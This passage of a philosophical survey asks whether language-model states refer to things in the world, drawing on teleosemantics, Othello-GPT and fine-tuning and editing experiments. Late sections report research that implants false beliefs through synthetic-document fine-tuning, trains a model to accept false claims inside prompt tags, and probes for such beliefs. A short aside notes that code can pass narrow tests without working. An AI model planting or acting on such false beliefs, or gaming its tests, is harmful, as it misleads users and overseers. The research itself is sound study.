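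According to teleosemantics, what the cells represent also depends on their history. Frogs whose cells fired at flies caught food and left more offspring, which is why frogs have such cells today. The cells' function is therefore to indicate flies, much as a heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to do so. When the cells fire at a pellet, they misrepresent it as a fly. A state can even be wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator.

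A function of this kind is more than a correlation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but, as Cojocariu observes, nobody thinks they have content. Nothing selected the rings for carrying that information.

The flies that the frog's ancestors caught were also small, dark flying things. Williams, following Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), explains why the cells are nevertheless about flies. Snapping persisted because the small dark things were mostly flies, or because they were nutritious, not because they were small and dark. This history is therefore a reason to think the cells represent flies rather than dark specks, but it isn't obviously a reason to think they represent flies rather than food.

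### Two conditions for a model

Evolution did not produce the states inside a language model, but Shea's account doesn't require it to have done so. He describes three processes that can stabilise a behaviour: natural selection, a contribution to the survival of one individual, and learning from feedback. A behaviour's outcome counts as a success if producing outcomes of that kind helped create or strengthen the behaviour in the past. If a rat learns to press a lever because pressing it brings food, a press succeeds when it brings food, even if none of the rat's ancestors ever saw a lever.

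Coelho Mollo and Millière build on this to state two conditions for referential grounding:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain.
2. The state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is easier to meet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) counts the success of probes as strong evidence that a model's activations carry information about the world. The model gets this information only through what people have written, but *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that people's own links to many of the things they talk about are just as indirect.

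Williams objects that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. This is a problem for a state that is supposed to indicate that a coconut is present. It is less of a problem for states that represent lasting facts, such as where Paris is, because many texts report those facts more or less correctly.

Cojocariu's objection is more general. If someone removes the fly, the frog's cells stop responding, whereas no fire burning today affects what a trained model's weights encode about fire. He says fires are part of the causal history of the model's states but are not coupled to them. The distinction is real, but if reference required present coupling to each referent, people could not think about Giuseppe Peano, who can no longer affect anyone's senses, and most reference to the past would be impossible.

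### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring. Training usually adjusts a single set of weights rather than choosing among competing models, so one can reasonably doubt that it selects anything.

The way training calculates its adjustments supports the comparison, however. Suppose that a weight θ affects the loss L only through the strength h of one feature. Then

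∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

The first factor on the right is how much the loss would change if the feature were slightly stronger. If the feature makes no difference to the prediction, this factor is zero and the update leaves the weight unchanged. If a stronger feature would have made the correct token more probable, the update strengthens the feature. Over many updates, training builds up features because of their effects on prediction, which is close to what Shea means by learning from feedback. Cojocariu rejects Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion, but he disputes only what gradient descent selects for, not that it selects.

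Some features survive training without having helped the model. A heart makes a sound as well as pumping blood, but hearts persist because they pump. Similarly, a direction found by a probe may be only a by-product of something useful. Experiments like the one on the Obama cell show that a state helps the finished model, but the second condition concerns what the state did during training. To test that, researchers could use copies of the model saved during training to check whether the cell's effect on predictions grew as the loss on texts about Obama fell.

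A reader of the Coelho Mollo and Millière blog post objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states lead to successful behaviour, so these states would seem to meet the same two conditions. A defender can accept this and say that a controller's state is about the temperature of a tank, since content in this sense requires no understanding. But the example shows that the two conditions are easy to meet, and that a state's content depends heavily on exactly what the process selected for.

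### Warsaw, Kraków and the next token

The pre-training loss, −log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), contains only tokens and the probabilities the model assigns them, and has no term for whether a sentence is true.

To illustrate this, Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model trained before the change also answers "Warsaw". It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to predict the most probable next token.

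Now suppose that, in the same example, pre-training continues on new texts, of which 95% say "Warsaw" and 5% say "Kraków", and that each name is one token. The next table compares the loss on that token for two imaginary models, using natural logarithms.

| Probabilities the model gives | Loss if the text says "Warsaw" | Loss if the text says "Kraków" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" 0.90, "Kraków" 0.02 | 0.11 | 3.91 | 0.30 |
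| "Warsaw" 0.02, "Kraków" 0.90 | 3.91 | 0.11 | 3.72 |

The second model is right about Poland, but its loss is more than twelve times as high as the first model's. Pre-training would therefore push it back towards "Warsaw". Williams concludes that pre-training stabilises a tendency to produce probable continuations. True continuations are often probable, but their truth doesn't drive the updates.

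This settles what counts as success for the model as a whole, but not yet what each internal state is about, because a part can have a more specific function than the whole. Evolution favours frogs that leave more offspring, but the cells in a frog's eye are about flies rather than offspring, because catching flies helped those frogs reproduce. Similarly, a model might predict text by keeping track of real capitals.

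Williams allows for this. If a prompt suggests a writer who is bad at geography, a model might start from the actual capital and adjust its answer towards a likely mistake. It would then represent the real relation between country and capital as a step towards predicting a false sentence. But a model might also go straight from "Poland" to "Warsaw" using the statistics of the two words. The loss alone doesn't determine which method a model learns.

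The example also affects how researchers should score experiments. Chen, Gan and colleagues moved city vectors towards and away from the cities' true coordinates and counted how often the models named the right country. Williams points out that these models had only been pre-trained, so on his account the experiment should have measured the probability the models assigned to the actual continuation.

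### Does compression lead back to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions it may fulfil by doing so. They argue that pre-training can sometimes give a model's states ultimate functions that involve the world, though they are more tentative about this than about fine-tuned models.

One argument starts from the fact that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Thousands of sentences depend on the Louvre being in Paris, including sentences about flights, hotels and the *Mona Lisa*. A model could memorise each sentence separately, or it could store the location once and use it to predict all of them. The second method needs fewer weights, so training should favour it.

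Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a text to which a model gives probability P can be encoded in about −log₂ P bits. The model with the lowest loss therefore gives the shortest code. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2024 result by Delétang and colleagues on this equivalence. They add that when a structured world generates the data, the most efficient compression should reflect the data's causes.

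This is a good reason to expect training to produce more than a list of word pairs, but the resulting states may track only the beliefs that explain the words. Texts about Poland have several causes, and the nearest one they share is what their writers believe. In the Kraków example, a state that tracks writers' beliefs predicts the texts better than one that tracks the actual capital. When the writers are right, the two states predict equally well, so the loss is no lower for the one that tracks the capital.

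There is also evidence that the proximate function affects how language models behave. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that McCoy and colleagues (2024) showed that the statistics of the training text strongly shape models' behaviour. They reply that a model may fulfil a world-involving function by being sensitive to word patterns, since these patterns contain so much information about the world. That is possible, but we would expect the same sensitivity if the model had no such function.

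### Othello-GPT

The clearest case for pre-training comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. So whether a move is legal depends on where each player's discs are, and a single move can change the colour of many discs.

Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. They gave it only sequences of moves, with no rules and no picture of the board, but found that its activations encoded the current board position.

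Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues found a simpler form of this code. For each square, directions in the activation space stood for "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predictions changed to match the new board. So the model uses the code to predict legal moves.

The Othello model encodes discs as "mine" or the opponent's rather than as black or white, which fits the idea that training selected this code for predicting legal moves. The rules are the same for both players, so predicting legal moves requires distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's, but not knowing their colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model's states acquired the function of carrying information about the board. If a state encodes "mine" for a square that holds the opponent's disc,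 it misrepresents the board.

The conclusion is limited because training rewards only legal next moves. If a disc doesn't affect which moves are legal now, training doesn't penalize an error about it until the error affects a later prediction. Training therefore selects less strongly for a complete and accurate representation of the board than for the parts that affect the model's predictions.

Othello also has nothing like the move from Warsaw to Kraków, because the rules and the list of moves together fix the position, so the board can't change while an accurate transcript stays the same. A critic can therefore describe the states as a summary of the transcript, and no result from the game would prove the critic wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière anticipate the objection that only relations among words are involved, and answer that a game has its own pieces, squares and rules, which are not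 parts of language.

Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a game position, unlike a city, can occur in many games on many boards. Paris is a particular thing, and facts about it can change while the preceding text stays the same. They themselves think that pre-training selects for world-involving states only in limited domains. Othello-GPT shows that training on text alone can build a state that tracks something beyond the text, at least where fixed rules connect the two.

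Coelho Mollo and Millière find another possible source of functions in the prompt. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave language models a few examples that paired colour names with numerical colour coordinates, then asked for the coordinates of other names. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the examples set a temporary standard that depends on what colours are like. Some research suggests that models handle such prompts by a process similar to gradient descent, although their weights don't change. But a process whose effects disappear when the prompt ends is at best a weak form of selection, and the prompt that sets the standard is again text.

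### Rewarding true answers

Chatbots go through further training, and this is where Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case for reference is strongest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. A more recent method, direct preference optimisation, does without the reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it reduces the loss

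L = −log σ(β [log (P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x)) − log (P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x))])

Here P is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, P₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its earlier behaviour.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank answers only by how true they are. Given "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Lyon", the judges prefer the first, and training strengthens the states that make it more probable. They argue that the Louvre's actual location determined which states were strengthened. States that survive this process have the function of tracking such facts, so a later false answer is a failure by a standard that depends on the world. The model doesn't need to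 be reliable, because a state can have this function and still contribute to a false answer, just as the frog's cells can fire at a pellet.

Williams agrees that the two stages of training select for different things. Pre-training cannot penalise a continuation for being false, but human feedback can. He takes this as an additional reason to expect fine-tuned models to develop structures whose function is to match the real world.

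Several critics think the argument doesn't show that training selects states to track the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 ICML paper, accepts the teleosemantic framework but argues that current models have trouble meeting its condition on selection history. It concludes that states in a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and ratings. It also argues that a system can understand without having states directed at the world. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant draws on the philosophy of science to defend a related view, that models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production constructed by their makers and don't represent the world directly.

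The Kraków example shows why beliefs are a serious candidate. Neither the formula for pre-training nor the formula for preference training contains facts about Poland. In preference training, those facts can affect the model only through the judge's choice of which answer to prefer. A judge who hasn't heard the news will prefer "Warsaw", and training will strengthen that answer. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues more generally that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide data and feedback, and that these people can distort the truths.

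A state trained on human ratings can be about the facts being judged rather than the judges' beliefs. Suppose a handler teaches a dog to sit beside suitcases that contain explosives, and gives it a treat when she believes it has found some. If she packed the suitcases herself, her beliefs are nearly always true, and we would say that the dog's nose detects explosives rather than her beliefs. The treats depended on her beliefs, but her beliefs depended on where the explosives were. Something similar may be true of ratings from judges who check their facts. When the judges all share a misconception, however, their ratings reinforce it, and no fact about the subject explains why the resulting state survived training.

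Unlike a language model, an explosives-detection dog can smell the explosives. Cojocariu makes this difference central. When the cells that indicate flies fail, the frog itself goes hungry. In human feedback, by contrast, the raters have the contact with the world, and the model receives only a score for its text. He therefore says that the model borrows its connection to the world from its raters.

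He illustrates the charge with settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because the air there would kill them, but the model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air. This shows that the model's states don't respond to its surroundings. The states could still be about something, though, since a frog in a laboratory full of pellets would also keep snapping. Teleosemantics bases a state's content on its history so that the state can keep that content in an environment where it no longer works.

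Coelho Mollo and Millière answer the charge that a language model's content is borrowed by arguing that how a state gets its content is a separate question from whether it has any. Most people have never handled enriched uranium and rely on experts for their connection to it, but their thoughts are still about uranium. The comparison is fair for uranium but less convincing as a general defence, because the same people have learned about water and chairs from their own successes and failures. A text-only model relies on others for its connection to everything, which Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge is a substantial difference from the biological case.

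Their argument also faces a problem with particular entities. Fine-tuning left most of the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B where they were. In preference training, a judge will have compared answers about Paris, but probably none about most small towns, and a term in the loss keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour whether or not that behaviour is accurate. A state for a small town may therefore survive fine-tuning because nothing disturbed it, rather than because training selected it.

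Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, explains how a new state can have a function. A chameleon's skin can take on a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, and the pattern still has the function of matching the background, because evolution selected the mechanism that produces it. Fine-tuning might likewise select a general mechanism for answering questions about places accurately, and a state for a town that no judge ever asked about could then inherit its function from that mechanism. The argument depends on whether models have such a mechanism and whether fine-tuning selected it for accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where preference training has emphasised factual accuracy.

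### Rewards that a program can check

Developers now often train models on tasks where a program can check the result. For example, a model writes a function, the program runs it on a set of tests, and the model receives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then raises the expected reward

J = E[r(x, y)]

where x is the task, y is the model's answer and r is the result of the check. People chose the tasks and wrote the tests, but nobody's belief about this particular function enters the reward. If every expert wrongly expected it to work, it would still fail.

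The part of Cojocariu's objection that concerns the raters does not apply here, because selection depends on what happens when the code runs, much as the selection of frogs depended on what happened when they swallowed something. He could still object that the model deals only in text and has nothing at stake. But Shea's third process requires only that feedback stabilise a behaviour, and running the program provides that feedback.

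How much this helps with Paris depends on the check. Checking answers by running code can select for states that track variables, files and programs, but the location of Paris rarely matters to any of these. Developers can also reward factual answers automatically by comparing them with a stored list, but people wrote the list. If Poland moved its capital and nobody updated the list, training would keep rewarding "Warsaw". A search tool that returns pages people wrote also depends on someone recording the change, although recent pages would include it sooner.

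Developers could instead check a model's outputs against measurements. For example, they could ask it to forecast tomorrow's temperature in Paris and score the forecast against the reading from a weather station in the city. The reward would not depend on anyone's beliefs about the weather. States that help the model tell Paris from Lyon would then survive partly because the two cities have different weather. Laboratory experiments could play the same role for chemicals or materials.

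Such rewards don't settle whether a state tracks the thing itself or only the measurement of it. If the weather station always read two degrees too high, training would favour forecasts that were too high by the same amount. When tests cover only a few inputs, a model can earn the reward with code that works on just those inputs. The frog raises the same difficulty, since a nutritious pellet would have served its ancestors as well as a fly. In each case, what the state represents depends on what explains why the behaviour persisted. If the check is usually accurate, the thing itself is a large part of that explanation.

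It also matters whether corrections were made during training or can still change the model's output, a distinction that Reynolds (2026) draws in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. A model can correct itself live if it runs its code, reads the error message and revises the code, but not if it writes the same code in one attempt. Reynolds argues that showing what a system's states refer to doesn't show which new errors the system can detect and repair.

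On a teleosemantic view, looking things up after training doesn't seem to give a model's internal states new functions. If a chatbot looks up the capital of Poland while answering a user, the result may correct the answer, but it doesn't change the weights or give the Warsaw vector a new history of selection. Only training that rewards the model for using such results could do that. Even then, the first states to acquire a function would probably be those that take in the search result, not those that stored the old answer.

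### Swampman

Many philosophers find one consequence of this reliance on history hard to accept. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and greets Davidson's friends. According to teleosemantics, none of Swampman's states is about the house or the friends, because nothing in him has a history of selection.

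The equivalent for a language model is a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights of a trained chatbot. The two models would give the same answers, and every probe and intervention would have the same result in both. Yet the Paris vector might be about Paris in the trained model and about nothing in the random one. Ordinary copies don't raise this problem because they inherit the training history of the weights they were copied from.

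Some defenders of teleosemantics accept the result. A piece of paper that happened to be identical to a banknote wouldn't be money, since money has to come from the right source. The result is also less drastic in Shea's version, because Swampman would begin to acquire content as soon as feedback stabilised his behaviour, for example when he learned which key opened the door. The random model would have no content while its weights stayed fixed, but further training could give it some.

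More troubling, teleosemantics says that the random model represents nothing, even though it gives the same correct answers about Paris as the trained model. We call the Paris vector a representation partly because this helps explain such answers. A defender can reply that the trained model's success is no accident, because training shaped its states to fit what people wrote or what was true, whereas the random model's success is an enormous coincidence. This reasonably explains why the trained model's states fit in the first place. It is less helpful for explaining the next correct answer, which both models produce in exactly the same way.

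For this reason, some philosophers define a state's function by what it contributes now. Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini, whose account Williams mentions as an alternative to Shea's, appeal to stable contributions to the goals of organisms. Swampman is alive and has such goals, so his states could have functions from the start. A language model doesn't need to survive, and on this approach its states would probably get their functions from the goals of the people who use it. The random model's states would then have functions just as the trained model's would, but what its Paris vector was about would depend on its users.

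## What happens to reference when a model is fine-tuned or edited?

A model learns about Paris from so many documents that nobody can reconstruct how each one shaped its Paris vector. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a new name to a trained model or changing one fact about an entity it already represents, because they then know exactly what they changed.

### City 50337

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes made up of the word "City" and a random number, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between the coded cities and known ones. In one example, the question was how far Santiago is from City 50337, and the answer was 11,800 kilometres. No example included both a city's code and its real name.

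The training data had 25,225 examples, 5,045 for each coded city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the coded one, so the model couldn't just learn that City 50337 is next to Versailles. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance so the answers wouldn't match figures the model had memorised.

When the researchers asked the fine-tuned models which city a code stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs that each used different codes. The models could also use what they had learned. Given five foods, one from the coded city's country and four from nearby countries, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%, where chance is 20%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it, the model did no better than the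 baseline. This suggests that the fine-tuned models learned which city each code stood for during training rather than working it out while answering.

In both training and testing, every prompt began by stating that a GPS company had given real cities unique IDs, so the models didn't have to infer that the codes stood for cities.

### Locating a city from its distances

Distances to known cities can single out an unknown one. Suppose the data put City 50337 about 880 km from Berlin and 1,050 km from Madrid. Each distance places the city on a circle, and the two circles cross at two points. One is Paris, and the other is its mirror image across the line from Berlin to Madrid, in the Alps near Mont Blanc. The distance to Rome shows which point is right.

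| Distance to | From Paris | From the point near Mont Blanc |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 880 km | 880 km |
| Madrid | 1,050 km | 1,050 km |
| Rome | 1,110 km | 620 km |

Berlin, Madrid and Rome are all too close to Paris to have been in the actual training data for its code. The model instead had inexact distances to about 500 cities farther away. A program could estimate the location x from these by minimising

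Σᵢ (dᵢ − d(x, cᵢ))²

where cᵢ is the location of a known city, dᵢ is the distance in the data and d(x, cᵢ) is the distance from x. The random errors have a standard deviation of about 115 km. If the known cities were spread evenly around Paris, 500 such distances would be enough to locate it to within roughly 10 km.

The fine-tuned models were much less precise, and their predicted distances to faraway cities were off by 283 km on average. Treutlein and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. When they used Ankara as the coded city, the model identified it as Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They used famous cities to get around this bias, so the 56% probably overstates how well the method would work for most cities.

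### What makes the code refer to Paris?

The code may refer to Paris because the experimenters chose Paris as the city behind it. It may instead refer to whichever city fits the distances and directions in the data. It could also refer to Paris because fine-tuning connected it to the model's existing Paris state, which gave it the same referent as that state.

These answers agree when the model identifies the city correctly, but they differ in the case of Ankara. On the first two answers, the code refers to Ankara because the experimenters chose that city and the distances fit it, so the model is wrong to say "Istanbul". If the connection to an existing state determines the referent, the code refers to Istanbul and the model has named it correctly. That seems implausible, because training repeatedly corrected predictions that fit Istanbul better than Ankara.

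On the inheritance view, the experimenters' choice starts a new causal-historical chain, so the code refers to Ankara whatever city name the model outputs. Teleosemantics gives the same result, because training kept the changes that improved predictions of distances from Ankara. A program calculated those distances from coordinates, so writers' beliefs about Ankara influenced them much less than they influence ordinary text. The case is harder for the structural view, because the code's distances fit Ankara but its connection to a name fits Istanbul. Defenders of the view need a way to decide which relations matter more.

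Distances alone also can't distinguish Paris from a café at its centre. The word "City" and the prompt's explanation rule out the café, and these words already have meanings. This resembles Koch's suggestion that a model could introduce a name through a description whose words inherit their meanings from people. So the experiment doesn't show that a pattern of distances can create reference on its own.

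### Does the code use the model's existing state?

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied how this kind of learning works inside Google's Gemma 3 12B. In one experiment, they left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a vector *v*, which they added at the tokens of the code in one layer:

h′ = h + v

Training the vector *v* on distances and directions from Tokyo let the model answer some questions about the coded city that the training hadn't covered. This worked when *v* was added in layers 14 to 16. The vector doesn't change how the model calculates distances or recalls facts, so the model must have been using abilities it already had.

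Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model already has a general representation of the city, and that *v* moves the code's state towards it. Prakash and colleagues (2024) similarly found that fine-tuning strengthened a model's existing mechanism for tracking entities in a text.

The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. An obvious way to make the code's state resemble Tokyo's would be to add the difference between the two:

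v = h(Tokyo) − h(code)

Differences of this kind also worked in early layers, but the trained vectors usually pointed in very different directions. In a related task, where the codes stood for mathematical functions, even vectors trained for the same function differed when training began from different random numbers. The researchers also extracted a Tokyo vector from a model they had fine-tuned in the usual way. The tokens closest to it included "teger" and "engender", which have nothing to do with Tokyo.

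So the later layers may treat many different vectors as Tokyo, or the code may pick up only some of Tokyo's associations. To find out, researchers could suppress the model's usual Tokyo state, as Yona and colleagues did with Obama's, and check whether the model could still answer questions about the code. Even if it couldn't, this would explain only why the code and the name "Tokyo" have the same referent, not why the original Tokyo state refers to the city.

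### A hundred cities in the Atlantic

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, added cities for which a model had no existing state. Park trained small models from scratch on questions about 5,075 real cities, with IDs such as c_0865 in place of names. The seven kinds of question included distances, angles and compass directions. The models never received coordinates, but a map of the world appeared in the activations of the model trained on all seven.

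Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned this model on questions about them. Training on distance questions improved only its answers about distances, while training on angle questions improved its answers to all seven kinds. Training on distance questions together with another kind often gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone.

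Park fitted a probe for coordinates on the real cities and applied it to the new Atlantis cities. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances as when it didn't. A model trained on Atlantis from the start placed its cities as accurately as the others, so their location in the ocean didn't cause the larger errors.

Treutlein and colleagues' models may have done better with distances because they could connect the codes to cities they had already learned about. This explanation is tentative because their data also included compass directions, and GPT-3.5 is a far larger model trained on ordinary text.

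If reference requires a place in the model's overall arrangement of cities, an internal state for a new city that falls outside that arrangement has no referent, even when the model gives the right distances. If reference only requires relations that the model exploits, the state could represent a location when the model answers questions about distance but not when it answers other questions. Teleosemantics allows something similar, since training selected the state only for predicting distances.

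Atlantis doesn't exist, however, and its distances came from invented coordinates in a file. The distances for real cities also came from coordinates in a file, so a real city's vector fits its file entry as well as it fits the city. Looking inside the model can't show which of the two the vector represents. Only the real cities' coordinates, though, trace back to people who measured where the cities are. This favours accounts that appeal to history, including the inheritance view, over accounts that appeal only to structure.

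### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Editing changes what a model associates with a name it already has. Many methods treat an MLP as a memory, an idea that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. If the matrix W_in holds the patterns that the neurons respond to, and *W* holds the vectors they add, then for an incoming vector *x*

k = σ(W_in x), output = Wk

Here *k* lists how active each neuron is, and σ is the function that computes this activity from the match. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) used this idea in a method called rank-one model editing (ROME). To locate a fact, they gave GPT models prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". They then repeated the prompt with random noise added to the starting vectors for the name, which made "Paris" much less probable. Finally, they restored activation vectors from the first run one at a time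 to see which ones brought the answer back. MLPs in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the name, so Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs help to store the fact.

To move the tower to Rome, ROME first finds k\*, the average neuron activity at the end of "Eiffel Tower" in several contexts. It then searches for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Rome", and changes the matrix:

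W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ / (uᵀk\*)

The vector *u* is calculated from k\*, the neuron activity for the tower's name, and from how neurons are usually active together. Multiplying the edited weights W′ by k\* now gives v\*, the output that leads to "Rome". For another name with activity *k*, the edit changes the output in proportion to uᵀk, which is small if the two names activate the neurons in sufficiently different ways.

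The edited model also answers "Rome" to many rephrased questions, but later work raised doubts about both parts of the method. Chen and colleagues note that the place where tracing locates a fact need not be the best place to edit it, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2024) found that editing methods often changed the chosen fact without consistently changing the facts that follow from it. For example, if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it must also be in Italy.

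In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with a newer method, AlphaEdit. In Llama 3.3 70B, AlphaEdit often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact, but the model didn't apply the change consistently in related tasks.

These results complicate the argument that a model saves space by storing a location once and using it in every relevant prediction. If the model stored the Eiffel Tower's location this way, a successful edit should also have changed the predictions that depend on it. The model may store the information several times, or ROME may change only one of several ways the model retrieves it.

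The edit doesn't help decide between the accounts of reference, because all three imply that the edited state is still about the Eiffel Tower. The tower's name has the same history, most of the state's associations still fit the tower, and the training that originally selected the state hasn't changed. All three accounts are also consistent with the model now misrepresenting where the tower is. Teleosemantics leaves a further question about what, if anything, the new part represents, because the editors chose v\* to produce the word "Rome" and not to carry information about any place.

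### New York in the Himalayas

Researchers can implant a false claim more deeply by training a model on documents that treat it as true. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 such documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. Another model wrote the documents, which included articles and textbook passages, based on a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. They did this separately for 24 false claims, including that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F.

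The fine-tuned models used most of the claims in new tasks. For example, a model trained on the claim about cakes might use the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven. Most of the claims also persisted when the researchers told the model it had been fine-tuned on something false, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. When a false claim appeared only in the prompt, the model often used it but dropped it when challenged in these ways.

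Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. After training on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used this law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to compare implanted claims with true statements. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a harder test on a smaller model, they fitted probes to separate implanted false claims from true ones, including some implanted in the same way. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all five about events after the model's original training data ended and three of five about earlier events. The probes may have detected something other than disbelief, since the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than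 ordinary web pages.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. One test claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. Training Qwen3-8B on documents about 10,000 false claims raised the rate at which it accepted new claims without mentioning the prompt from 9% to 86% on simple questions. This acceptance was weaker under challenge than that of a model fine-tuned directly on one claim.

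They also decoded words from the model's middle layers while it processed answers based on the false claims. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" often appeared. In the retrained model, these words were about as rare as they were for true claims, which suggests that the model no longer marked the false claims as false internally. Sutradhar and Roger say they use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the claims.

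Direct fine-tuning on a single false claim about one entity also made models worse at telling other real entities from invented ones such as the "Ondari River". Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones were real, and comparing the average probability of "real" for each group. The model that took its claims from the prompt kept most of its ability to tell them apart.

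New York is a harder case for the accounts of reference than the Eiffel Tower, because the documents can change many of its associations at once. On the inheritance view, the name still refers to New York if the documents continue its established use. On the structural view, the answer depends on how many associations change. It is a separate question how many false beliefs a state can contain and still have the same referent. Teleosemantics allows two answers: the state might keep the function it acquired in pre-training and now misrepresent New York, or further training might give it the function of tracking the documents' false claims. Training on those documents rewards the false answer, so no fact about New York explains why that answer was strengthened.

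These experiments test what models say about New York and whether they treat the claims as true, but they don't settle whether the model's internal state for New York still refers to the city. Researchers could learn more by fitting a probe for latitude and longitude before fine-tuning and applying it again afterwards. If the probe then placed New York in the Himalayas but Brooklyn where it was before, the training would have changed one entity's position and left much of the surrounding structure intact. If Brooklyn moved too, there would be more reason, on the structural view, to say that the group of states still represents New York and its surroundings, but in the wrong place.

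### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that a model can learn a fact in one direction without learning it in the other, which they called the reversal curse. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented people, such as one that named Daphne Barrington as the director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*. The models could name the film when asked about Barrington, but not Barrington when asked who directed the film. For facts learned with the name first, the correct name was no more probable as an answer than a random one.

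The same problem affected facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of the cases tested, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as Pfeiffer's son.

To see why this is surprising, let A be the director and B the film. By Bayes' theorem,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B)

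When the training text puts Barrington first, the updates teach the model to produce the film's title from her name, but they don't directly teach it to produce her name from the title. In a system with one consistent set of probabilities, making the title more likely given her name would usually make her name more likely given the title too. A language model doesn't calculate one probability from the other. ROME has the same limitation, because it changes what the model recalls from "Eiffel Tower" without making the tower a more likely answer to a question about landmarks in Rome.

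The reversal curse is evidence that a model doesn't automatically create one shared state when a sentence says that two names belong to the same person. If it did, the model should be able to produce either name when given the other. But the curse doesn't show that models never have shared states. Sakata and colleagues found that models partly group different names for the same entity, and many of those names occur in both orders in ordinary text.

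The coded cities may not be an exception. Treutlein and colleagues asked their models which of five codes was in France. This required matching a country to a code, but the question listed all five codes, so a model could have recalled the country for each one and chosen the match. A stricter test would ask for the code of Paris without listing any codes. The models could also reverse mathematical functions, perhaps for a different reason. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned to invert simple functions in pre-training.

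The reversal curse remains a problem for fine-tuning, though researchers can reduce it by including facts in both directions in the training data. Models can usually reverse a fact given in the prompt, and Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that they often generalise better from prompts than from fine-tuning. Park still lists the curse among the poorly understood effects of fine-tuning. Boshi Wang and Huan Sun (2025) argue that the curse arises partly because a model represents a concept differently when reading it as the subject of a sentence than when predicting it as the object.

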